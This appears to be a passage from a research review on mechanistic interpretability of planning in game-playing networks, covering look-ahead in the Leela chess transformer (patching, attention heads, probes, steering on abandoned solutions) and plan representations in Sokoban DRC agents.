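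The same pattern appeared across the full puzzle set. In layer 10, patching the target square of the third move reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The researchers also recorded the largest effect in each puzzle from any other square, excluding the altered square and the first move's target. Those maxima averaged only 0.55, enough to lower 50% to 37%. This is good evidence that the third move's square holds something Leela depends on, because the comparison always used the most influential of the remaining squares.

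When the opponent's reply landed on a separate square, patching that square had no comparable effect. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be too obvious to matter. Alternatively, making Leela miss the best reply may not make the first move look worse.

### From the future square to the present one

Information at h4 can affect the knight's move only if attention carries it to a square that determines that move's score. The researchers patched one attention head at a time and found that head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had the largest average effect. In 29.8% of puzzles, its strongest connection ran from the third move's target square to the first move's, which in the example would be from h4 to g6.

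They then set this connection to zero. In just over 10% of puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5, equivalent to its probability dropping from 50% to 18%. Removing L12H12's other 4,095 connections together had much less effect. So large an effect from one connection is notable, given that the network has about 1.5 million attention connections. But in most puzzles the effect of zeroing the connection was smaller, so L12H12 can't be the only route.

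Other heads seem to compute the consequences of the third move. The researchers found 22 heads whose attention follows knight moves, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If the third move was a rook move, they blocked the rook heads from carrying information out of the move's target square, except to the square the rook had left. They used only puzzles that continue past the third move, so that it had consequences to compute. The log odds of the correct first move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect, so general disruption is an unlikely explanation.

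Finally, they trained a probe to find the third move. It gives each square *y* a score, which is a dot product:

s(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_1)

Here *h_1* is the state of the first move's target square, *h_y* is the state of square *y*, and *U* and *V* are learned matrices. In the example, the probe would compare the state of g6 with the state of each of the 64 squares, and h4 should score highest. A second probe of the same form predicts which square the piece comes from.

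The probe for the target square was most accurate after layer 12, at 92%, compared with 15% on a network with random weights, so the probe isn't solving the puzzles by itself. But it could be combining information that the trained network holds for other reasons, such as which squares each piece attacks. The interventions are stronger evidence of look-ahead because they change the network's move.

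The conference version of the paper adds that the results also hold for Leela's value network, which predicts the game's outcome. As Jenner and colleagues point out, the two networks share most of their layers, so this was to be expected.

### Sorting puzzles by where the pieces land

Cruz worked separately from the original team, apart from discussions with Jenner, but used the team's code, fine-tuned network and main set of puzzles. The results for three-move lines are therefore mostly a reanalysis of the original data. The new parts are the longer lines, including a further 2,200 seven-move puzzles, and puzzles with two plausible solutions.

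The original study found stronger effects when the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move. Cruz therefore sorted the puzzles by numbering each line's target squares in order of first appearance. In the example, the knight moves to g6 (1), the pawn captures on g6 (1 again) and the rook moves to h4 (2), so the pattern is 112. Three moves to different squares would be 123. In the five-move pattern 11223, the opponent twice captures on the square where the player has just moved, and the player then moves to a third square.

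Cruz analysed patterns with at least 50 puzzles and looked separately at lines with and without checkmate. Patching the squares that pieces start from had a negligible effect, so the labels leave them out.

### The fifth and seventh moves

Patching the fifth move's target changed the odds of the first move in most five-move patterns. The size of the effect depended on how the fifth move related to the two moves before it. Cruz found a similar ordering for the third move and, less clearly, for the seventh.

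| The last three moves of the line | Effect of patching the third move | Effect of patching the fifth move | Effect of patching the seventh move |
|---|---|---|---|
| The opponent captures the piece that just moved, and the player then moves elsewhere | Strongest (112) | Strong (11223) | Small |
| All three land on different squares | Intermediate (123) | Moderate (11234) | Small, about the same as above |
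| The player captures the piece that the opponent just moved | Weakest (122) | Barely any (11233) | Smallest |

One possible reason for the last row is that capturing a piece that has just arrived is often the natural response, so the first move may depend less on preparing for the capture. The ordering has exceptions, and Cruz seems to have worked it out from the same puzzles that support it, so it would be more convincing if it also held on new puzzles.

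The evidence for the fifth move is fairly good, at least in some patterns, because changing its square affects Leela's choice. The evidence for the seventh is weak. In the pattern 1123456, patching its square had a small effect, and a probe on Leela predicted the move only slightly better than a probe on a random network. Cruz describes the seventh move as probably the limit of the network's look-ahead. The seventh move is the player's fourth, so "seven moves ahead" includes the move that Leela is choosing and three replies by the opponent.

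The way Cruz selected seven-move puzzles may have weakened the signal. Cruz required Leela to give at least 50% probability to each of the first three moves, but not to the fifth or seventh. In some puzzles, Leela might not have played the correct seventh move even after reaching that position, so it would have been unlikely to represent that move earlier. Jenner and colleagues avoided this problem by requiring Leela to find all of the player's moves.

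Probes also predicted the opponent's moves with high accuracy, although patching the squares of those moves had no significant direct effect. The fourth move was harder to predict than the fifth. Leela may store the opponent's moves less directly than its own, or store them without using them.

### Do the same heads serve different depths?

In the pattern 11223, attention head L12H12 carries information from the fifth move's square directly to the squares of the first and third moves. In three seven-move patterns, it carries a small amount from the seventh move's square to the first's. It responds most strongly when the opponent has just captured the piece that moved, whether that happens at the start of the line or later. This suggests Leela learned a general way to link such moves, instead of a separate mechanism for each depth.

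In some five-move patterns, however, another head in the same layer, L12H17, matters more. It has little effect on three-move puzzles, yet in longer lines it still mainly connects the third move to the first. So a head that matters only in longer lines doesn't necessarily carry information about the most distant moves.

Head L12H12 has a larger role in lines that lead to checkmate, and L12H17 in lines that don't. The knight sacrifice is a 112 puzzle that ends in mate, so it is close to an ideal case for L12H12. No single head had a strong effect in the patterns 122 and 123, where Leela may spread look-ahead over many heads or depend on it less.

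Cruz's rules for when each head is active don't always hold. In the pattern 12334, for example, L12H12 should have carried information from the fifth move, but mostly carried it from the third. The rules are useful summaries of the results, but they aren't yet an algorithm that predicts what Leela will do.

### Following one line and comparing several

Jenner and colleagues tested only whether Leela looks ahead along one line to see if a move works. They did not test for search, which also involves following other moves and comparing the outcomes, and they list this as a limitation.

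To test for look-ahead along alternative lines, Cruz looked for puzzles in which Leela gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%. Each first move had to lead to a clear reply and a clear third move, and the target squares of the two first moves and two third moves all had to be different. Only 609 of about four million puzzles qualified, and the four patterns with published patching results have between 36 and 111 puzzles each.

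When Leela was choosing between lines A and B, patching the target square of B's first move consistently made A's first move more likely, which is unsurprising because the patch directly damages B. Patching the target square of B's third move often had the same effect. This is good evidence that Leela represents a future move in each line and that both moves influence its choice.

But Cruz's result doesn't show that the network compares the two lines internally. Leela could evaluate each line separately and still produce this result, because its last step turns the scores of all moves into probabilities that add up to 1. Suppose A has a probability of 50%, B has 45% and the other moves share 5%. If patching lowers B's score by 1 and leaves A's score unchanged, A rises to 70% and B falls to 23%. Measuring A's score before it is turned into a probability would show whether damaging B had already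 affected A.

Evidence from a newer Leela network also suggests that candidate moves are processed separately. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, identified the 100 features that most influenced each of the two leading moves in a position. On average, the two sets shared about 13 features, or about three when the network's output strongly favoured one move. Removing a feature also affected other features for the same move more than features for the rival move. The network could still compare the moves using the few features they share.

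In the puzzles with two candidate lines, L12H12 also appeared to handle each line independently, linking that line's third move to its first. But in a few positions that Cruz composed by hand, each with two separate ways to force mate in two, the head also linked the third move of one line to the first move of the other. Cruz interprets this as a sophisticated evaluation of several winning lines. It could equally be a mistake on unfamiliar input, because none of the four million Lichess puzzles seemed to have two such solutions, and Leela sometimes missed both mates.

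### What hard puzzles leave out

The puzzles were meant to be ones where look-ahead is useful, so the results don't show how often Leela relies on it in ordinary games. Selection also changed the mix of tactics. The opponent's reply landed on the first move's target square in 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original ones. Many of the puzzles in that 83% involve sacrifices like the knight on g6. The averages describe the remaining 17% less well, because the effects there were mostly weaker, and removing L12H12's connection between the third and first moves mattered less than removing all its other connections together.

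Jenner and colleagues excluded puzzles that Leela gets wrong, since they wouldn't know which wrong line to look for. This also excludes cases in which Leela finds the right move in its middle layers but then outputs a different one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) reported such cases in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*.

Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching. Leela may have seen so many knight sacrifices followed by a rook mate that it recognises the whole sequence and marks h4 as part of it. A future move would still influence the present one, so this would count as look-ahead. But a network that had learned only familiar sequences would do worse on new combinations than one that could work through the moves in any position. Filtering the puzzles with a weaker network removes the simplest patterns, but Leela is nearly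 300 times larger and could have learned many more.

Cruz suggests testing positions unlike those in the training data, or chess with slightly different rules. If L12H12 still linked the right squares after a rule change that altered the best third move, a memorised sequence would be a much less likely explanation.

### Tests on other chess networks

Cruz's study shows that the original result holds under a more detailed analysis and extends to longer lines. It can't show whether other chess networks look ahead, because it uses the same network and similar methods.

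The best evidence from another network comes from a single position in the study by Lin and colleagues. They examined BT4, a newer and wider Leela transformer, using transcoders for its feed-forward layers and similar interpretable units for attention. The position is a mate in two with the same winning moves as the original example. Features for a rook attack were active at h4, and attention units carried that information to g6, where the knight lands. The researchers had selected features by removing each one and measuring the change in the move's probability, so the features affected that probability and did not just correlate with the right answer.

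This is a useful check because the researchers, tools and network weights are all different. But it gives only one successful example, not a success rate across many puzzles. BT4 also comes from the same developers as the original network and likewise treats squares as tokens. Without search, BT4 solved 99.6% of mates in one, 97.0% of mates in two and 70.7% of mates in five. The decline is consistent with limited look-ahead, but longer mates may also involve rarer patterns.

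Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, studied Maia-3, which imitates human players at a chosen rating. Raising the rating from 700 to 2500 made deeper attention heads more important. This shift was larger for a puzzle's winning move than for the best alternative, by 0.15 layers for mates in one, 0.10 for mates in two and 0.12 for mates in three. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the difference was not clearly larger for longer mates. Litman did not look for future moves inside the model, so the experiment is not a direct test of look-ahead.

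Research on other chess networks mostly concerns how they represent the current position. *Chessformer* (2026) found features in Maia-3 for tactics such as forks and pins. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained models on the text of games and found that they track the board state. A 2024 blog post, *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead*, was meant to make the original experiments easy to run on other Leela networks, but its section on other models is still empty.

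No comparable test seems to exist for convolutional chess engines, which process the board with small filters instead of attention. These engines keep a separate state for each square, so researchers could patch the target square of a future move in much the same way. But because there are no attention heads to remove, researchers would need another way to trace how the information reaches the present move. In models trained on game text, each input position holds a character from the list of moves, not a square. Researchers would first have to find where the model stores a future move, as they had to do for a future word in the rhyme studies.

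## Chess: solutions that Leela finds and then abandons

The look-ahead studies used only puzzles that Leela solves. Jenner and colleagues left open how the network combines look-ahead with simple rules of thumb, which matters most when the two favour different moves. Sandmann and colleagues studied puzzles that Leela gets wrong and found thousands in which the correct move ranks first at an earlier layer but not in the final output. The original tests still detect look-ahead in these "forgotten puzzles".

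*Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2025) presented the discarded solutions as one sign that Leela's preferences don't develop smoothly from layer to layer. The November 2026 version of the paper has a new title and makes a stronger claim, that learned preferences for safe play override look-ahead.

### Reading a move from every layer

Leela has 15 layers, numbered 0 to 14, and produces move probabilities only after the last one. To read a preference from layer 9, for example, the researchers run the network normally through layer 9 and set the attention and feed-forward outputs of all later layers to zero. Leela's unchanged output stage then turns the result into move probabilities. This is a version of the logit lens, a technique from research on language models.

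Leela rescales the whole residual stream after every attention and feed-forward step, so the researchers kept the later rescaling but dropped the constants that go with it. Keeping the constants changed the share of solved puzzles by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer. The researchers also avoided decoders trained to match the final output, because these would hide the disagreements they were looking for.

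To test whether the readings were meaningful, the researchers played chess using each layer's top move. The table gives ratings from a tournament between the layers and from blitz games against other bots on Lichess. The two scales are not comparable. In the Lichess games, the layer bots sampled their first five moves from the layer's probabilities to vary the openings.

| Move read from | Tournament rating | Lichess blitz rating |
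|---|---|---|
| Input | 351 | 545 |
| Layer 0 | 609 | 631 |
| Layer 5 | 993 | 815 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 | 860 |
| Layer 11 | 1117 | 946 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 | 1205 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 | 1482 |
| Final output | 2268 | 2099 |

Leela's playing strength hardly changes between layers 5 and 10, then climbs steeply. The last layer adds about 600 rating points in the tournament, enough to score about 97% against layer 13. Any explanation of why the last layer drops correct solutions must also account for how much it improves Leela's play.

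### Which puzzles count as forgotten

The main set comes from the same 900,000 Lichess puzzles as the original study, with nearly the same filters. Sandmann and colleagues report the same stricter limits for the weaker network as Cruz does, so these are probably the limits in the shared code. A puzzle counts as forgotten if the correct first move is Leela's top choice at some earlier layer but not at the end. Leela must also give more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves once the game reaches them. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 solved puzzles that passed similar filters.

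Many of these cases involve a smaller change than the name suggests. The correct move still led at layer 13 in only 3,781 of the puzzles (44%). In the rest, it had lost the lead earlier. The correct move's median probability fell from 26% at layer 13 to 16% in the final output. In one puzzle, a pawn move beat the winning queen sacrifice by 36.1% to 36.0%.

The definition also gives a move many chances to qualify, since it has to rank first at only one layer. Early layers often favour captures and checks, and puzzle solutions often begin with one. A useful baseline would be how often an equally plausible but wrong capture ranks first at some layer and then falls behind another move.

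Leela solved 88.6% of a general set of 10,000 puzzles. The steering results described below imply that about 450 of the roughly 1,140 failures were forgotten puzzles. Four other Leela networks of different sizes also had correct solutions that led at an earlier layer but not in the final output, although the researchers tested the causes in only one network.

### A queen capture on f1

In the paper's main example, Black can force mate in two by capturing on f1 with the queen. The conventional chess engine Stockfish rates every other move as clearly losing. The table shows the probability of several moves, in per cent, at different layers.

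| Black's move | Layer 0 | Layer 6 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Final output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes f1 (correct) | 45.7 | 47.9 | 60.3 | 88.3 | 30.6 | 5.8 |
| Queen takes h2 | 23.8 | 31.0 | 23.3 | 3.3 | 3.1 | 0.2 |
| Queen takes g3 | 15.0 | 12.3 | 6.3 | 2.3 | 11.0 | 0.2 |
| Knight to c7 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 12.5 | 2.2 |
| Queen to d7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 7.4 | 24.7 |
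| Queen to c8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.4 | 37.0 |

The correct move has the highest probability from layer 0 onward, but this doesn't show that Leela has already found the mate at that layer. Four queen captures share 98% of the probability there, and three of them lose. Leela seems to start with a crude preference for capturing with the queen.

The network separates the two captures at layer 12, where the winning capture rises from 60% to 88% and the capture on h2 falls from 23% to 3%. Quiet moves then become more likely at layer 13, and the last layer chooses a queen retreat to c8. The retreat isn't safe, since Stockfish puts Black nearly five pawns behind after it.

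The knight sacrifice on g6 from the original study followed a different pattern. It first became the leading move at layer 9, reached 53% at layer 12 and fell to 33% at layer 13, but the last layer raised it to 71%. A late drop is therefore not enough to tell which solutions Leela will abandon.

### The look-ahead tests on forgotten puzzles

Sandmann and colleagues used the code from the original study but not its fine-tuned network. They ran Leela as its developers released it, with the real history of each game, and found the same look-ahead pattern on solved puzzles, so the fine-tuning didn't create it.

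For activation patching, they needed altered positions in which the solution no longer works. The original rule required the correct move's probability to fall below 10%. This makes little sense when that move often starts near 10%, so they instead required its log odds to fall by at least 1. After further exclusions, 5,597 forgotten puzzles remained.

As on solved puzzles, patching the squares of future moves had a much larger effect than patching unrelated squares. The researchers counted look-ahead as present in a puzzle if patching the third move's target square had a larger effect than 95% of patches to random squares. By this measure, look-ahead was present in 85.9% of the forgotten puzzles.

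They then cut the connection between the squares of the third and first moves in L12H12, the main look-ahead head from the original study. This lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of forgotten puzzles, about the same share as in the original study. In 61.6% of them, it had a larger effect than cutting the head's other 4,095 connections together. Two of the four other heads that Cruz had linked to look-ahead behaved similarly, and the other two had no visible effect.

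On puzzles whose solutions Leela finds and then abandons, probes identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on puzzles it solves. Part of the gap may come from the puzzles themselves, because probes on a network with random weights also did worse on the first group.

Look-ahead therefore operates on most forgotten puzzles in the same way as on solved ones. The abstract's claim ruling out "a failure of the algorithm" is too strong to apply to every puzzle, given the lower probe accuracy and the 14% of forgotten puzzles in which patching found no clear sign of look-ahead.

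It is also less certain that look-ahead put the correct move in the lead. The researchers tested this on 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the correct move led at layer 13. Cutting the L12H12 connection took the correct move out of the lead at that layer in 29.9% of the puzzles, compared with 9.8% when they cut all the head's other connections. Cutting a matching connection in a second head as well raised the figure to 44.4%. These figures are lower bounds on look-ahead's effect, because the information can take other routes. But the correct move kept its lead in more than half of the puzzles even with both connections cut, and a simple preference for checks and captures could explain some of those cases.

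### Measuring a preference for safe play

To find out what replaces the solutions, Sandmann and colleagues measured which kinds of move each layer favours. They used terms from an older version of Stockfish that score features of a position, such as the safety of a king or the threats against a player's pieces. For a term *c* and a layer *ℓ*, the preference is

Δc_ℓ = Σ p_ℓ(m) × (c after move m − c now)

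where *p_ℓ(m)* is the probability that the layer gives to move *m*, and the sum covers all legal moves. As an invented example, suppose a sacrifice lowers the safety of the player's own king by 40 points and a retreat raises it by 20. A layer that gives them 80% and 20% has a preference of −28. One that gives them 10% and 90% has a preference of +14.

Across 10,000 positions from computer games, the early and middle layers favoured moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. The late layers shifted towards moves that protect Leela's own king and reduce the opponent's threats. This fits the forgotten puzzles, where 98.3% of solutions begin with a capture, check or sacrifice, and Leela plays a quiet move instead 68.3% of the time.

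The researchers steered against the preference to test whether it causes the mistakes, since a trend across layers doesn't show that. For each term and layer, they computed the direction in the residual stream that most increases the preference in the final output, averaged over ordinary game positions. They then added or subtracted that direction at all 64 squares.

The best setting reduced the influence of the opponent's threats on Leela at layer 13, just before the final layer. It raised the share of solved puzzles in the general set from 88.6% to 92.4%, measured on puzzles not used to choose the strength. Leela solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed, but failed 129 it had previously solved. The setting also recovered 71.7% of the separate set of forgotten puzzles. Random directions helped far less.

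This is good evidence that a preference related to safety contributes to the mistakes. It is weaker evidence that steering only uncovers a solution Leela already had, because the same setting also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in which the correct move never ranked first at any layer. Puzzle solutions are mostly aggressive, so making any player more aggressive could improve its score.

The researchers tested a version of this objection, that the steering directions just promote captures, checks or sacrifices. Terms that separated these kinds of move better tended to steer better, with a correlation of 0.45 for recovering forgotten puzzles. But all four safety terms worked better than this relationship predicted, though the term for the safety of the player's own king did so only slightly.

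Steering at layer 2 gives more direct evidence of the override. It recovered 240 forgotten puzzles in the general set, but the correct move's probability stayed close to its usual course through the middle layers. About three-quarters of the gain came in the final layer, so the steering mainly weakened the late change rather than helping Leela find a better solution earlier.

### Other reasons for the wrong move

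Leela learns to match the results of a search, so it might have learned to prefer the safe move from that search. Sandmann and colleagues checked this by running the search on every forgotten puzzle with the settings from Leela's training. The search spent an average of 93.1% of its visits on the correct move and ranked that move first in 99.4% of puzzles, so training on these positions would have taught Leela the solution. The researchers suggest that these positions probably never came up in training, and that Leela applies a preference that works well in ordinary games.

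The mistakes could also be a side effect of a last step that is generally useful. On the solved puzzles, layer 13 ranks the correct move first only 76.7% of the time. The final layer therefore corrects about 5,500 of those puzzles, but it drops the solution in the 3,781 forgotten puzzles where layer 13 ranked it first. A layer that revises so many choices can be expected to lose some correct ones. The safety account adds a reason why the final choice in these cases is so often a quiet move.

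Another possibility is that Leela's look-ahead is less conclusive on forgotten puzzles. Its estimate of the player's winning chance averages 21.6% in these positions, compared with 63.0% in solved ones. After the correct move, the average for forgotten puzzles jumps to 75.6%. In the f1 example, the estimate goes from 1.4% to 99.8%. Leela can therefore evaluate the position as winning one move later, but its estimate before the move doesn't indicate that it has already found the win.

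Sandmann and colleagues explain that Leela's estimate of its winning chances is low because it is unlikely to play the winning move. When they average its winning chances after each legal move, weighted by its own move probabilities, they get 23.0%, close to the direct estimate. The low estimate is therefore compatible with an override, but also with a look-ahead signal that was always too weak to decide the move.

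### What a reproduction should measure

Look-ahead still affects the final output in the forgotten puzzles. Cutting the L12H12 connection in the f1 example lowers the correct move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. The mechanism passes a causal test even though Leela plays a different move, because the test measures whether the mechanism changes a move's probability, not whether the change is large enough for Leela to play that move.

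Someone could therefore reproduce every look-ahead result on a new chess network and still not know how often look-ahead decides its moves. Finding out would require choosing positions without regard to whether the network solves them, then counting how often it follows the line it represents. A long search corrects nearly all the mistakes that the bare network makes on forgotten puzzles. The complete engine finds the correct move in 53.7% of these puzzles when it can examine up to 8 positions, and in 99.1% when it can examine up to 2,048.

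The rhyme studies have a similar gap. Hanna and Ameisen traced circuits only for couplets that Qwen3 rhymed successfully, so their graphs can't show whether the same circuit is active when a rhyme fails. If a model retrieves the right sound but writes a word that doesn't rhyme, it failed in a later step. Testing the failed couplets would separate these cases from ones in which the model never retrieved the sound.

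## Sokoban: finding the plan in separately trained agents

Most of the chess results come from one trained network, but for Sokoban, three groups trained their own networks of the same design. Two of the groups looked for a plan inside their networks. Both found one, made up of directions attached to squares of the board, and both changed the agent's behaviour by editing those directions. The two groups disagree about whether the network compares plans before it follows one.

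### Why a wrong push can be fatal

In Sokoban, the player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can push only one box at a time and cannot pull, so a box in a corner is stuck there, and a box at the entrance to a corridor may block everything behind it. One careless push can make a level unsolvable long before the player notices. The levels in these studies have four boxes, four targets and a playable area of 8 by 8 squares.

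*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the DRC network, which DeepMind trained by model-free reinforcement learning. The network plays the game, and training adjusts its weights to increase its reward. Each move carries a small penalty, putting a box on a target earns 1 point, and finishing the level earns 10. The network had no simulator of the game and no built-in routine for trying out moves in advance.

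The DRC keeps a separate memory for every square of the board. Each time a layer runs, it updates each square's memory using that square, its neighbours and a summary of the whole board. DRC(3,3) runs its three layers three times per move, and each pass through all three layers is called a tick. Unlike the chess network in the original look-ahead study, the DRC keeps its memory from one move to the next, so it could build a plan and retain it across moves.

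After a billion training steps, DRC(3,3) solved 99% of unseen levels of ordinary difficulty. An agent with a learned simulator of the game, trained in the same framework, solved 84%.

### Extra time to think

Guez and colleagues looked for signs of planning other than a high score, such as whether the agent benefited from extra time. They forced it to stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, while the board stayed the same and the network kept updating its memory. On medium levels, which a weaker network had failed to solve, the success rate rose by about 5%. A simpler recurrent network without a memory for each square didn't improve.

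More time would help an agent that works out a plan, but it would also help one that starts with an empty memory and needs a few steps to build up a useful description of the board. Researchers have to examine what the memory contains to tell the two apart.

### Directions on the squares

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained their own DRC(3,3) for 250 million steps, after which it solved 97.3% of unseen levels. They guessed that it might store its plan square by square, and looked for two properties:

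- **Agent direction:** the direction of the agent's next step onto the square.
- **Box direction:** the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square.

Either property can also be "never" if the event won't happen again in that level. The correct labels depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers recorded whole games and then labelled the earlier boards.

Each of their linear probes used only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for one square to predict up, down, left, right or "never". Most squares are "never", so a probe could be highly accurate without finding any of the plan. The researchers therefore used the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect probe and falls when a probe misses real moves or predicts moves that don't happen.

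Averaged over the five answers, the layer 2 probes scored 0.93 for box directions and 0.86 for agent directions. Probes given only the square's contents on the raw board scored 0.25 and 0.23, but that is a rather weak baseline because a single square contains little information about the level. Raw-board probes given the surrounding 3 by 3 squares scored 0.52 and 0.46, still far below the probes on the network.

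Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network stores a numbered list of moves. They trained probes on a layer's entire memory to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead. These probes did only slightly better than probes trained on the raw board, so the plan seems to record what will happen at each square but not when.

### Forcing a detour

To test whether the network uses these directions, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. In some levels the agent has to walk to another part of the board, and in others it has to push a box to a target. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route.

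The researchers intervened by adding vectors taken from the probes to the network's memory. At every step, they added the "never" vector to squares on the short route. They also added the vector for the correct direction at the start of the long route, until the agent or box had set off that way. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent then solved the whole level by the long route. The table gives success rates on 200 levels of each type, made from 25 designs in eight orientations each.

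| Vectors added | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent directions | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Random, in the same levels | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box directions | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Random, in the same levels | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Random vectors often worked too, and their success varied widely from one set to another. Disturbing the short route is apparently sometimes enough to send the agent the other way. The box result in layer 3 is the most convincing, because random vectors almost never produced it. When the researchers left out the "never" vectors, success fell, especially for the agent's route. Much of the effect on that route therefore came from closing off the short path rather than from pointing to the long one.

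### A corridor level, step by step

In one of their levels, the plan changes before the agent moves. The agent stands just below a box, and the square above the box is a target. That target is also the only entrance to a corridor 14 squares long, with another box and target at the far end. Pushing the nearest box up earns a point at once, but it seals the corridor and loses the level.

The researchers made the agent wait for five steps, which gave the network 15 ticks, and used a probe to read the agent's planned route:

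1. After the third tick, the route begins with a step up, which would push the box onto the target. This is what the agent does when it doesn't have to wait.
2. Over the following ticks, another part of the route grows backwards from the box at the far end of the corridor towards the entrance.
3. The route reaches the entrance, so the agent now has to walk across the square that the first push would have filled.
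4. The first part of the route changes. The agent will push the nearest box to the right instead, and then enter the corridor.

After the wait, the agent solved the level. Bush and colleagues repeated the test with corridors of four lengths, using 80 levels for each. The agent needed no waiting steps to solve at least half of the levels with corridors of 2 squares, one step for 6 squares, two for 10 and three for 14.

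One would expect this if the network has to extend a route back to the entrance. The delay alone would be weaker evidence, because the layers mostly pass information between neighbouring squares, so information from the end of a long corridor takes longer to arrive however the network uses it. The decoded route is stronger evidence because it shows the plan growing in the right direction and the first move changing afterwards.

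The researchers also tested whether an intervention could replace the extra time. They used 200 similar levels, none of which the agent could solve without that time. Adding the vector for stepping into the corridor, or the one for pushing the box aside, let the agent solve levels it had failed. Success depended on the layer, and in layer 2 the box vector did no better than a random one. Still, these successes are hard to explain as disruption, because disrupting the agent should not help it solve levels it normally fails.

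### Box directions on harder levels

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a DRC(3,3) for 2 billion steps and released it with their code. It solved 99.3% of ordinary test levels and 76.6% of medium ones. Making it wait six steps raised its success on medium levels by 4.7%, close to the original figure.

In a 2025 revision of their paper, they adapted the probes from Bush and colleagues and tested them on the hardest standard levels. The adapted probes read all three layers at a square. The box probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened.

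They also changed the intervention. Bush and colleagues always added the same vector, however strongly the network already represented the direction. Taufeeque and colleagues added only as much as they needed to reach a chosen score:

h′ = h + p × max(0, α − h · p) / ‖p‖²

Here *h* is the memory at the square, *p* is the probe's vector for the wanted direction, and α is the target score. As an invented example, let *p* be (3, 4), *h* be (−1, −0.5) and α be 30. The current score, *h · p*, is −5, so it has to rise by 35. The squared length of *p* is 25, so the researchers would add 35/25 = 1.4 times *p*, which gives (3.2, 5.1) and a score of 30. Adding *p* once would give a score of 20. The researchers also set the scores of the other directions to zero.

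The table shows how well each probe predicted the agent's future behaviour and how often changing the probe's output changed that behaviour to match. The "next box" probe predicts which box the agent will move next, and the "next target" probe predicts which target it will fill next.

| Probe | F1 score | Average effect | At least one direction works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box direction | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
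| Agent direction | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

Box directions had by far the strongest effect. Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that many failures came when the new direction would have left a box stuck, for example against a wall. So they report a best case, which counts a success if any of the three alternative directions works without trapping the box. This raises the success rate from an average of 49.3% to 82.5%, but allowing three attempts would raise it even if their explanation were wrong. If each attempt worked 49.3% of the time, independently of the others, at least one would work 87% of the time. The best-case figure is therefore little evidence for their explanation, and the average better measures how strongly one edit controls the agent.

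Editing the agent directions succeeded more than 90% of the time for Bush and colleagues and 7% of the time for Taufeeque and colleagues, but their tests were very different. Bush and colleagues repeatedly edited a whole route in levels where the agent was free to walk either way. Taufeeque and colleagues edited one square at one moment, in hard levels where the agent often has a box to push. When they used a simple level of their own with two equally good paths, the agent probe did determine which path the agent took. They conclude that the agent follows its box plan when it has one and uses the agent directions as secondary guidance.

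The effects of single edits also wore off. When the researchers stopped steering a box after four steps on a nearly empty level, the agent switched to a shorter route. The network evidently keeps revising its plan as it plays.

### Walking in circles

Taufeeque and colleagues also examined why waiting helps. In levels that the agent solved only after six steps of waiting, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't wait. In one level, without waiting, it moved box C first and then blocked the way for box B while pushing box A. After waiting, it pushed A into place first and left room for the others. Across many levels, the decoded plans became longer and more accurate during the wait. Longer waits eventually stopped helping, and success dropped slightly beyond 16 steps.

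The agent sometimes gains extra time to compute by walking in a circle back to where it started without touching a box, even though every step lowers its score. The researchers found 13,702 such cycles on medium levels, most starting within the first five moves. Forcing the agent to wait for six steps removed about 75% of these early cycles.

The agent tended to circle when its plan was poor. On hard levels, the box plan's F1 score was 51% at the start of a cycle, compared with 68% at the same point in levels without a cycle. The score then improved by 0.96 percentage points per step during the cycle, compared with 0.60 outside cycles.

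The researchers also retrained the network with an extra action for standing still and varied the penalty for using it. When standing still carried a smaller penalty than moving, the agent stood still more often, but the total number of steps it spent in cycles or standing still stayed about the same. This suggests that training rewards the delay itself. Some cycles may still be accidental, since a quarter of the early ones still occurred after the forced wait.

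Bush and colleagues found that during the first 50 million steps of training, the directions became easier to decode at about the time the agent began to benefit from waiting. Many abilities improve together early in training, so this is weaker evidence than the interventions provide.

### Does the network search?

Both groups conclude that the network represents a plan and acts on it. Bush and colleagues also describe a search that works forward from boxes and backward from targets, extends several routes at once and evaluates them. Taufeeque and colleagues report, with low confidence, that the network does not search.

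Part of the disagreement comes from definitions. Bush and colleagues require an agent to evaluate its plans by predicting their consequences, and they count dropping an unworkable route as evaluation. Taufeeque and colleagues reserve "search" for a process that generates several plans, predicts how good each outcome is and selects the best. A network that extends one route until it hits an obstacle and then tries another would meet Bush and colleagues' standard but not Taufeeque and colleagues'.

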